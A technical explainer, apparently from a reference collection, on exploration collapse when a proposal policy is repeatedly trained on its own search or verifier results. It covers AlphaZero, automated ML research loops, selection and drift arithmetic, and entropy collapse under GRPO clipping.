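# Exploration collapse when search results are distilled back into a proposal policy

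## The loop of proposing, searching and distilling

Exploration collapse is a loss of variety in what a learning system tries. It can occur when a system improves itself by repeating a cycle in which a model proposes candidates, a search tests them, and training changes the model so that it proposes the better ones straight away next time. The candidates may be moves in a board game, answers to a mathematics problem or ideas for a research project. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess this way in 2017. Research groups have since begun to apply similar cycles to machine-learning research, where a language model writes the ideas and automated experiments score them. If the model comes to favour a few kinds of idea, the experiments will test few ideas of other kinds.

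The *proposal policy* is the model that generates candidates. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that gives each available option a probability. *Search* means using extra computation or experiments to find out which proposals are good, and the *verifier* scores them. The verifier can be the rules of chess at the end of a game, a proof checker, an experiment, or another trained model. *Distillation* here means training the proposal policy to produce directly what the search found to be good. Repeating this cycle is called *expert iteration*.

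### One round in a board game

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learns chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. AlphaZero's proposal policy is a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, along with a value, a single number that estimates how the game will end.

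In an invented example, the network gives the four legal moves in a position, A to D, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The search then runs 800 simulated continuations from this position, guided by these probabilities and some random noise, which is added so that unlikely moves are tried too. Most of the early simulations start with A, but the opponent has a strong reply to it, so the results are poor and the search shifts towards B. By the end, the search has visited A 300 times, B 440 times, C 50 times and D 10 times, or 0.375, 0.55, 0.0625 and 0.0125 of the total.

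AlphaZero draws its move from these shares, then repeats the procedure for each side in turn until the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities in each position come closer to the search's shares and its value comes closer to the game's result. For the moves, training reduces −Σ π log p, where π is the share of visits that a move received and p is the network's probability for it. For a given π, this sum is smallest when p equals π. A network that fitted this position perfectly would give move B a probability of 0.55 without any simulation, so the next search from there would start with B as the most probable move.

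Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tried it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They called the fast network the apprentice and the slow search the expert, hence the name. DeepMind independently developed the same cycle for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the same year, and then extended it to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

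The loop gives each search a better starting point, because the policy begins it where the last one ended. Anthony and colleagues measured this benefit in Hex. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without search, the trained network won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided version beat the plain one in 97 percent of games. Consulting the network made the search about twice as slow, but giving the plain search twice as many simulations instead won only 56 percent of games against the original. Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat guided searches from earlier in the process.

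However, the policy learns by imitating the search, so the strength of the search limits how much the policy can learn in one round of training. If the search finds nothing better than the policy's own first choice, the policy stays roughly the same.

Much of the gain also comes from searching selectively. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it played in a 100-game match without losing a game. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which concentrates the search on the most promising lines. This selectivity helps as long as the lines the network leaves out are in fact weak.

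### One round in research

The research version of the loop replaces moves with ideas and simulated games with experiments. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a loop in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Its task is to improve the training recipe of a 124-million-parameter model in nanoGPT, a compact public code base for training small language models. One round goes as follows.

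1. The proposal policy, a language model called Qwen3-30B, reads the existing code and writes 128 ideas for improving it, each in ordinary language.
2. A second language model turns each idea into a change to the code. It drafts ten versions and gets up to two chances to repair a draft that does not fit the existing files.
3. Each changed program trains a small model for 25 minutes on eight graphics processors. A full batch in parallel takes 1,024 of them.
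4. The reward for an idea is one divided by the validation loss, a measure of how badly the small model predicts text that it has not seen. An idea whose code fails gets zero.
5. Training compares each reward with the average of the batch, and makes ideas above the average more probable and ideas below it less so.

The updated policy writes the next 128 ideas. Only this model changes; the one that writes the code stays as it was.

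Strictly speaking, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, with no tree search between the policy and its training signal. The search consists of running the whole batch of ideas and measuring the results. The cycle still resembles expert iteration, since the tests in one round determine what the policy proposes in the next, but it differs from AlphaZero's in two important ways. First, each test takes far more time and compute. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for a chess move in 40 milliseconds, while a single idea for nanoGPT occupies eight processors for most of half an hour, so each idea gets one trial. Second, AlphaZero starts from a list of all legal moves and ends with a share of the simulations for each one, but nobody has a list of all possible research ideas, so an idea that the policy doesn't write down gets no score.

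When experiments take this many resources, a model's predictions can replace some of them. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a verifier on the recorded history of code repositories, including failed changes, to predict how useful a proposed change would be. They then trained the policy against those predictions. Once the policy is trained, the verifier ranks its ideas, and a coding agent tests only the best. Each round therefore needs far fewer real experiments, but the policy learns to propose ideas that the verifier rates highly, and these may not work.

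### Two measures of breadth

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over its options. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A policy that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the maximum for four options. A policy that gives one option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each has an entropy of about 0.043 + 3 × 0.066, or 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 4 for the even policy and about 1.2 for the peaked one.

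A language model makes a choice of this kind each time it writes a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The entropy of the choice depends on the place in the sentence, so researchers usually report an average. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), which studies training with rewards that a program can check, defines policy entropy as the entropy of the next token averaged over each response and then over responses and prompts. Researchers often use this average as a proxy for exploration. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), for example, treats it as a direct proxy for the variety of reasoning paths that a model can sample.

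The other measure, pass@k, ignores the probabilities and looks at results. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems that their model Codex solved at rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Putting those rates into the formula gives:

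| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

At k = 1, the easy problem contributes most of the average. At k = 100, the two easier problems are almost certain to be solved, so the remaining difference comes from the hard one. This is why pass@k at large k is used to measure coverage, the set of problems or solutions that a policy can reach. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have an average pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 100 the first policy's average is almost 1 and the other's is still exactly 0.5.

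In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula underestimates pass@k on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k from the n contains at least one correct attempt. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one success in 200 attempts, the estimated rate of 0.005 gives a pass@100 of 0.39, while the corrected estimate is 0.5.

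For one of their smaller models, the best temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. More randomness makes each attempt worse on average but helps when only the best of many counts.

Applying pass@k to research takes some care. The metric assumes that attempts are independent draws from the same model for the same prompt, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) centers its critique on this assumption. A search that shows the model its earlier results before asking for more ideas violates the assumption. Most experiments also return a score with no natural line between pass and fail, so the nearest equivalent to pass@k in research is the best score in a batch of k ideas.

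### Three things called diversity

Papers use the word "diversity" for three things: randomness in a policy's choice of the next token, variation in the wording or code of its proposals, and the spread of its proposals over different methods. A policy can be high on one and low on another. Zou and colleagues measured them separately and found that wording can stay varied while proposals concentrate on a few methods.

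Policy entropy measures next-token randomness, so it can understate or overstate how much a policy explores. Suppose that a proposal is 40 tokens long and that the first token names one of five kinds of method. A policy that picks evenly among the five and is certain of every later token has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of entropy at the first token. Its average is only 0.06 bits per token, so it appears to have stopped exploring. A policy that always proposes the same method but picks evenly between two synonyms at every token averages 1 bit per token.

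Comparing finished proposals shows how varied their wording or code is. One simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens two ideas share divided by the number that appear in either. Si and colleagues tried it as part of a reward.

To measure method-level diversity, someone has to list method families, which are groups of ideas with a shared underlying approach, and assign each proposal to one based on its content. For nanoGPT, Zou and colleagues use five families: changes to the system and its low-level code, to the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights), to the architecture, to attention, and to the loss function. Where no list exists, they have a language model supply the labels. One can then count the families in a batch, take the share of the largest, or apply the entropy formula to families instead of tokens. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized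 Alignment Failures* (2026) applies the entropy formula to the methods that AI research systems proposed, using between seven and ten families depending on the problem. Because ten families allow more entropy than seven (3.32 bits against 2.81), the study divides each result by its maximum to get an evenness between 0 and 1.

Two of the ideas that Si and colleagues collected for nanoGPT show why wording is a poor guide to how much proposals differ. "Learned Residual Connection Weights" adds a learned weight to each residual connection, the path that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. The weight sets how much that connection counts. "Skip Connections with Learned Residual Weights" is described in terms of alternative paths for gradients and adaptive scaling. It adds some further shortcuts, but its main component is also a learned weight on the residual path.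 The two proposals are worded differently, but a research group that had tried one would learn rather little from trying the other.

How much they count as one method depends on how the families are defined. The same collection contains a proposal to give each attention head (one of several parallel units inside an attention layer) its own learned scaling factor. This is also a learned multiplier on part of the network's output, so a fine-grained list might group all three ideas together. The five-family list would probably put it under attention, separate from the other two. A figure for method-level diversity therefore means little without the list of families used to calculate it.

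One round of the loop does not necessarily narrow a policy by any of these measures. In the chess position with four moves, the search corrected an overconfident network, and distilling its result would raise the entropy from 1.23 to 1.33 bits. Over many rounds, the policy determines which candidates each search tests, and the results determine the next policy. The range of proposals can narrow, as it did for Si and colleagues, whose research policy ended up with 119 of 128 proposals on just two ideas.

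## Why repeated distillation concentrates a policy

The argument that the loop narrows a policy over many rounds is about directions, which are groups of similar candidates, such as a method family in research or one way of solving a mathematics problem. The argument has five premises.

1. The loop tests only the directions that the policy proposes. This is false if candidates also come from elsewhere, such as a list of legal moves, random noise or a person.
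2. Distillation makes a direction more probable if its proposals scored well. This is false if the scores say nothing about the directions, and it hardly matters if all directions score about the same.
3. A direction with no proposals in a round yields no evidence and loses probability to directions with good results. This is false if training on one direction also raises others, or if bad results elsewhere free up some probability.
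4. Nothing in the loop raises that direction again. This is false if the system guarantees every direction some share of the tests, adds outside data, or penalises departures from a reference policy (a fixed earlier model).
5. Some directions lost this way were worth more than those that remain. This is false if early scores are a good guide to what each direction can deliver.

The first four premises predict that the policy will narrow, and the fifth implies that the narrowing is harmful. These two claims need separate evidence because a policy also narrows when it learns to avoid bad directions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) draws the same distinction in defining collapse for models that learn from verified answers. Under this definition, moving probability from failed attempts to successful ones counts as learning. A policy collapses when it concentrates on a few kinds of valid solution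 and suppresses others that the initial policy produced reasonably often.

### Selection compounds

The simplest kind of distillation keeps the proposals that passed the verifier and trains the policy to imitate them. This method is now a standard step in training language models, and Russo (2026) analyses it in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

Suppose that direction i has probability pᵢ and that its proposals succeed at rate sᵢ. In a very large batch, a fraction pᵢsᵢ of all proposals come from direction i and succeed. The fraction that succeed from any direction is Σ pⱼsⱼ, the policy's average success rate. A policy that imitates the successes perfectly therefore gives direction i a new probability of

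pᵢsᵢ / Σ pⱼsⱼ

A direction gains if it succeeds more often than the policy's average, and otherwise it doesn't. The next round multiplies by sᵢ again, so after t rounds

pᵢ(t) ∝ pᵢ(0) × sᵢ^t

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. A head start in probability is a fixed factor in this formula, while an advantage in success rate grows with every round. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that the process converges to the best available option, but only among options that the initial policy could already propose. A direction that starts at zero stays there.

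If success rates change over time, perhaps because a direction runs out of easy improvements, the product of the rates in each round replaces the power sᵢ^t in the formula. If the verifier gives graded scores, the average score replaces the success rate. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) contains this version of the update, which multiplies the old probability by the expected return and then rescales the result.

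Consider three directions. A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and succeed at rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. With unlimited samples, the formula gives:

| After round | A | B | C | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

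C is the best direction by a wide margin, yet it takes five rounds to overtake A. A gains a little in the first round because its success rate of 0.5 is just above the average. The entropy over directions rises from 1.08 bits to 1.30 by the fourth round as C catches up, then falls to 0.25 by the tenth. So selection ends in a narrow policy even when it works perfectly. The narrowing is harmless here if only the success rate matters, since the policy has settled on the best of the three directions.

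Selection can also be very slow. Russo gives an example of two options that succeed at rates of 0.495 and 0.505 and start out equally probable. One round of imitation raises the better option's probability from 0.5 to 0.505, which closes 1 percent of the gap to the best possible policy. Repeating this update, it would take about 110 rounds for that probability to reach 0.9.

### When a batch misses a direction

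Real batches are finite, so the policy can lose C by chance. If it makes only 20 proposals in the first round, the chance that none of them comes from C is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance that C has no successful proposal is slightly higher, at 0.40, because a proposal from C can also fail. A policy refitted only to the successful proposals then gives C a probability of zero, and later rounds can't raise it because they only multiply it. A will probably then win out over B, leaving the policy with a success rate of about 0.5 when C offered 0.9.

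C can be lost even after one good round. About ten of the 20 proposals succeed on average. If one of ten winners comes from C, C's probability doubles to 0.1, but there is still a 12 percent chance that the next batch contains no proposals from C.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general rule for models that learn from generated text: a word with frequency p is absent from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. The same rule applies to research ideas. Si and colleagues tested 128 ideas per round. A batch of that size would almost never miss a direction that the policy proposes with probability 0.05, but it would miss one proposed with probability 0.01 about 28 percent of the time.

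In the simplified model, a direction's probability can drop to exactly zero. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* points out that a language model generally leaves some probability on everything it could write, so collapse concentrates probability without removing options. This may not help much in practice, because if a direction's probability has fallen to one in ten thousand, a loop that tests 128 ideas per round needs about 54 rounds for an even chance of seeing it once.

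Whether a policy can get stuck like this depends on the update rule. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, studied the question for a fixed list of actions with fixed positive rewards, where the policy sees the reward only for the action it samples. They compared two rules for changing the scores from which the policy computes its probabilities:

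- Natural policy gradient adds an amount proportional to the reward divided by the action's current probability. Whichever action comes up gains, because all rewards are positive, and the others lose ground.
- Ordinary policy gradient raises the sampled action's score in proportion to the reward times (1 − p), so the steps shrink as the policy becomes sure of an action.

Under the natural version, any action, including the worst one, has some chance of ending up with all of the policy's probability. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating. The ordinary version converges to the best action in probability, but its cautious updates make it slow. Mei and colleagues also prove that a method that has only its own samples to learn from can't converge faster than a rate of 1/t and still be certain to find the best action. They assume that rewards contain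 no noise, so their guarantee doesn't carry over directly to experiments with variable results.

*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) had found this trap in a problem with two options and traced it to the baseline, the number that training subtracts from each reward. If the baseline is too low, a bad option's reward is still positive after the subtraction, so each time the policy samples that option, it becomes more likely to sample it again.

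When training imitates winners, an untested direction loses probability because each winner gains probability at the expense of everything absent from the training data. The nanoGPT loop of Si and colleagues instead compares rewards with the batch average, so some of the probability that below-average ideas lose can pass to directions the policy didn't propose. Poor results in a favoured direction can therefore slightly raise the probability of untested directions, while good results still lower it.

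### Drift among equally good directions

So far, proposals from the same direction have sometimes worked and sometimes failed. In many mathematics problems, however, a given complete solution is always right or always wrong. If the unit is a complete solution, its success rate is therefore either 1 or 0, and raising that rate to any positive power leaves it unchanged. The first round of filtering removes the wrong solutions. Every remaining solution passes, so further rounds of perfect imitation don't change the policy.

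Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong solutions have the rest. One round of distillation moves the correct ones to 0.8 and 0.2, and further rounds leave them unchanged. A verifier that only marks answers right or wrong gives no reason to prefer one split to another. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where greater accuracy doesn't determine how a model should divide its probability among correct solutions.

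With finite samples, however, the split moves at random, and the randomness accumulates. Suppose that several directions are equally good and that the new policy copies the mix of directions among N winners. Take two proposals from the new policy. With probability 1/N, both copy the same winner and so share its direction. Otherwise they copy two different winners, which differ in direction as often as two proposals from the old policy did. The chance that two proposals differ therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N each round. If this chance starts at H₀, its expected value after t rounds is

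H₀ × (1 − 1/N)^t

For five equally probable directions, H₀ is 0.8. With 50 winners per round, H falls to 0.4 in about 34 rounds, and with ten it does so in fewer than seven. N is the number of winners the policy learns from, so a stricter filter speeds up the decline even when all directions are equally good.

This calculation comes from population genetics, where it describes genetic drift, the chance loss of genetic variants in small populations. In the standard model of drift, the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of the last. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that a simple learner retrained on samples of its predecessor's output follows this model exactly. The paper also borrows Muller's ratchet, the idea that a population that never mixes its genes can't recover a variant once every copy is gone. Only the irreversibility carries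 over, because the biological ratchet depends on harmful mutations accumulating and Gilestro's version has none.

Riis distinguishes drift from selection by noting that under drift, the expected share of any variant stays the same from one generation to the next. The actual shares still fluctuate, and a variant whose share reaches zero can't return. So among equally good directions, a direction's chance of being the last survivor equals its starting probability. A direction that starts at 0.7 would take over in 70 percent of runs without being any better than the rest.

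Running the whole loop several times from the same initial policy can help distinguish selection from drift. Strong selection should lead to the same direction each time, whereas drift should sometimes lead to different ones. The test works poorly if the initial policy already has a clear favourite, because drift will then usually lead to that favourite too. When two directions are nearly equal in quality, as in Russo's example, chance plays a large part in the outcome, because selection needed 110 rounds to give the better option a clear lead, while drift with 50 winners halves the variety in 34 rounds.

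Theorists disagree about whether equally good solutions keep their proportions when there is no sampling error. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others to the same question. In their model, GRPO preserves the ratios among correct answers when there is no noise, but noise from finite batches makes the policy drift until a few answers dominate. For STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning when the answer is right, they predict a winner-takes-all process in which any correct solution with an early lead pulls further ahead, even without noise.

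The prediction for STaR conflicts with the formula for perfect imitation, which multiplies the probabilities of two correct solutions by the same factor and so preserves their ratio. The prediction can hold only to the extent that real training departs from perfect imitation, which is plausible. Averaged over all samples, ordinary policy gradient changes an option's score by p × (reward − average reward), where p is the option's probability. If two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 1, and the average reward is 0.5, their scores change in proportion to 0.20 and 0.05, so the ratio between their probabilities grows. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of reinforcement learning with a noisy verifier, similarly describes the competition among good answers as a coordination game in which the larger shares grow.

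### What a network does with untested directions

Both the selection formula and the drift calculation treat directions as separate entries in a list. A neural network stores them in shared weights, so training on one direction changes the others too. Training on a successful optimizer idea could raise the probability of a related but untried idea about the loss function, or lower the probability of an architecture idea that had done well. A direction that the policy doesn't propose therefore tends to become less likely, but not always.

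In experiments on tasks other than research, models have lost variety both faster and more slowly than drift alone predicts. Gilestro trained several kinds of network repeatedly on their own output. Two networks that generate sequences spread probability onto items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, though they also kept producing spurious items. A network that generates images concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found a mixed pattern in OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, which lost more rare words than drift predicts in the first round of copying and fewer in later rounds.

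None of these networks learned from rewards or proposed research ideas, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for a research policy. They do show that rates in real training can be higher or lower than drift predicts. They also show that a surviving option may be an artefact. A policy that still writes ideas in a neglected family might be blending remembered phrases, and those ideas could be worse than its earlier ones in that family.

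### When narrowing is a loss

A policy can lose a good direction through bad luck in a small batch, as with C. It can also lose one because of errors in the verifier, especially when the verifier shares the policy's preferences. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines an extreme case, TTRL, which trains a model without answer keys by rewarding the attempts that agree with the model's most common answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent of the time, a large batch will reward the wrong answer. Perfect imitation of the rewarded attempts would then eliminate the right answer in a single round.

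Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on a set of 500 mathematics problems and tested it on the same problems. Its pass@1 rose from 67.4 to 79.3 percent, while pass@16 fell from 89.6 to 83.2 percent. A single attempt became more likely to succeed, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved within 16 attempts. They call this selection-induced diversity collapse and stress that it removes alternatives that could have corrected a mistaken majority.

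Filtering can concentrate a policy even when the verifier doesn't count votes. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models judge their own answers to school mathematics problems, then trained them on the answers that passed. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, and the benefit of filtering almost disappeared within two or three rounds. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. If they are right, the filter discarded some of the answers that a broad search is meant to find.

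Narrowing can be a loss even with a perfect verifier and unlimited samples, because the direction with the best average result may not have the best single result over many tries. Suppose direction A always yields an improvement of 1, while direction D yields 20 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.4. Training on the average shifts the policy toward A. However, 100 tries of D include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87, so their expected best result is about 17, compared with 1 for A. D has the higher expected best result with as few as three tries.

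The selection formula shows how quickly the loop gives D up. If A and D start at 0.5 each, every round multiplies the odds of D by 0.4, so after five rounds its probability is about 0.01. Here is what happens to a batch of 100 proposals:

| | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of D | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Average result | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Expected best result in 100 proposals | 13.0 | 1.4 |

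The policy has improved by about 40 percent on the measure used in training, but its expected best result has fallen by almost 90 percent. This drop comes from optimizing the training objective correctly, not from unlucky proposals or scoring errors.

How serious this is depends on what the proposals are for. If a system answers a user's question only once, average quality matters most, and A is the right choice. Research is often different because a group can test a hundred ideas and keep only the best one, which favors D. Failed ideas still use up experiments, and D has an advantage only when there are enough tries to find its rare successes, so a group that could run only one or two experiments would do better with A.

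Changing what counts as success can change which options a policy concentrates on. Russo considers policies that learn only from results above a threshold, in a simulated problem with 100 options. One option reliably scores around 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold helps the policy find the reliable option faster than training on the average does. If the threshold is very high, the policy shifts toward the volatile options, because they cross it more often, and its average result gets worse. Volatile options are less of a problem for a search that keeps only its best result, which is why some training objectives reward the best of a batch instead of the average.

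## Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning for language models

Narrowing is best documented in language models that learn to solve mathematics and programming problems. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The program may compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests. The model is the proposal policy, and the checking program is the verifier. Policy entropy usually collapses early in RLVR, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

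### One update

Much of the research uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. Training then gives each answer an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly than a common one. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including tokens that did not affect the result.

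If all eight answers to a problem are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem because no answer is better than the others. When the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all eight answers are wrong 92 percent of the time.

Writing answers takes a lot of computation, so training usually updates the model several times on each batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and researchers call the later updates off-policy. GRPO tracks the change with a ratio r for every token, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training maximises the average over tokens of

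min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip function holds r between the two limits and ε is commonly 0.2. If the advantage is positive, training has no reason to raise the token's probability further once r passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it has no reason to lower the probability further once r drops below 0.8.

### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out when an update lowers entropy. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, called a logit, and a token's probability p is proportional to exp(z). If training changes the scores by small amounts Δz, the entropy H changes by approximately

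ΔH ≈ −Σ p (log p + H) Δz

The average of log p is −H, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above or below average. This makes the sum a covariance:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above average together. Natural policy gradient, the first of the two update rules that Mei and colleagues compared, makes Δz proportional to the advantage A. Entropy then falls if the more probable tokens have higher advantages, and rises if the less probable tokens do. Ordinary policy gradient uses p × A instead of A, which gives more weight to probable tokens.

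The three directions from the selection example show both cases. At the start, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their success rates differ from the average by +0.005, −0.095 and +0.405. C is the best direction but the least probable, so the covariance is −0.03 and entropy rises. By the fifth round, C has become the most probable direction, the covariance is +0.06, and entropy falls.

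Language models in RLVR mostly start out in the second situation, because their most probable answers are already more likely to be right. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and treated each whole answer as one action. The covariance started large and shrank but stayed positive throughout, and the drop in entropy at each step followed a very similar curve. The covariance was higher on easy problems than on hard ones.

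A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, the average covariance over all tokens was 0.003, but the top 0.02 percent averaged 5.65.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive a similar formula for single tokens that also includes clipping. Its sign depends on whether log p + H is positive, so the dividing line between a "probable" and an "improbable" token is p = exp(−H). If the model is choosing evenly among four options, for instance, the line is at 0.25. This gives four cases:

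| | Probable token | Improbable token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The model samples probable tokens more often, so the left-hand column has more effect. Correct answers therefore tend to lower entropy and wrong ones tend to raise it. Hao and colleagues confirmed this by training on each kind separately. Entropy collapsed quickly with only correct answers and stayed high with only wrong ones.

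They also object that Cui and colleagues' estimate assumes the same entropy for every problem in a batch, which is rarely true. On three Qwen models, the correlation between that estimate and the measured change in entropy was between 0 and 0.05, compared with about 0.4 for their own formula. This weakens the covariance as a forecasting tool more than as an explanation, because Cui and colleagues compared the general course of two curves over training, and a rule can match a long trend while predicting individual changes badly. Both derivations also assume that training can change each score independently, which isn't true of a network with shared weights.

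### What clipping adds

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) raises a further objection to the covariance estimate. In the case it examines, the estimate implies constant entropy, but entropy changed depending on the clipping.

The clip limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With an upper limit of 1.2, raising a token's probability from 0.01 stops improving the objective once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because even a probability of 1 would be a ratio of only 1.11. At 20 percent growth per batch, a token would need about 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5, however high its reward. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of GRPO and found that most involved low-probability tokens.

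The lower limit has the opposite effect. It preserves some variety by stopping training from pushing a rare token in a wrong answer below 0.8 times its old probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove this asymmetry in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* and propose using the two limits to control entropy.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured both limits by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model's entropy before training was about 0.37. With four updates per batch, they obtained:

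| Clipping | Entropy after training |
|---|---|
| Standard, r between 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.018 |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 |
| Lower limit reduced to 0.72 | 0.016 |
| Lower limit raised to 0.88 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |

Clipping isn't the whole cause, since entropy fell by more than 80 percent without it. Entropy also fell to 0.118 in another run with only one update per batch, where clipping never takes effect because the ratio is exactly 1 when training computes the update.

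Increasing the number of updates per batch from one to two and then four also reduced the final entropy, from 0.118 to 0.023 and then 0.018. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 44.1 to 45.0 percent, while pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 71.3. The extra updates also raised the reward on the training problems, so Jin and colleagues suspect overfitting. When they raised the upper clipping limit, more updates made entropy rise faster, so repeated updates amplify whichever trend the clipping produces.

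Less varied training data also lowered entropy. Jin and colleagues compared random subsets with subsets of equal size built by clustering similar problems, and the clustered subsets led to lower entropy at all sizes but one. Variety had less effect on accuracy. A model trained on 616 clustered problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

The model also became overconfident as its entropy collapsed. Before training, it gave its correct answers clearly higher probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed more when Jin and colleagues added a term that pushed entropy down, and less when they added one that pushed it up. The model's confidence would therefore be a less reliable guide for a search that uses it to decide what to test.

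### Does accuracy depend on entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, with nothing in the training to hold entropy up. On average, 73 percent of the loss of entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They found that a curve with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relation between accuracy R and entropy H in every run:

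R = −a exp(H) + b

If H is computed with natural logarithms, exp(H) is roughly the effective number of options per token. Accuracy rises as this number falls, reaching a ceiling of b − a when the number is 1. A curve fitted to only the first 36 steps of a run predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve, so the constants seem to depend on the model and the data.

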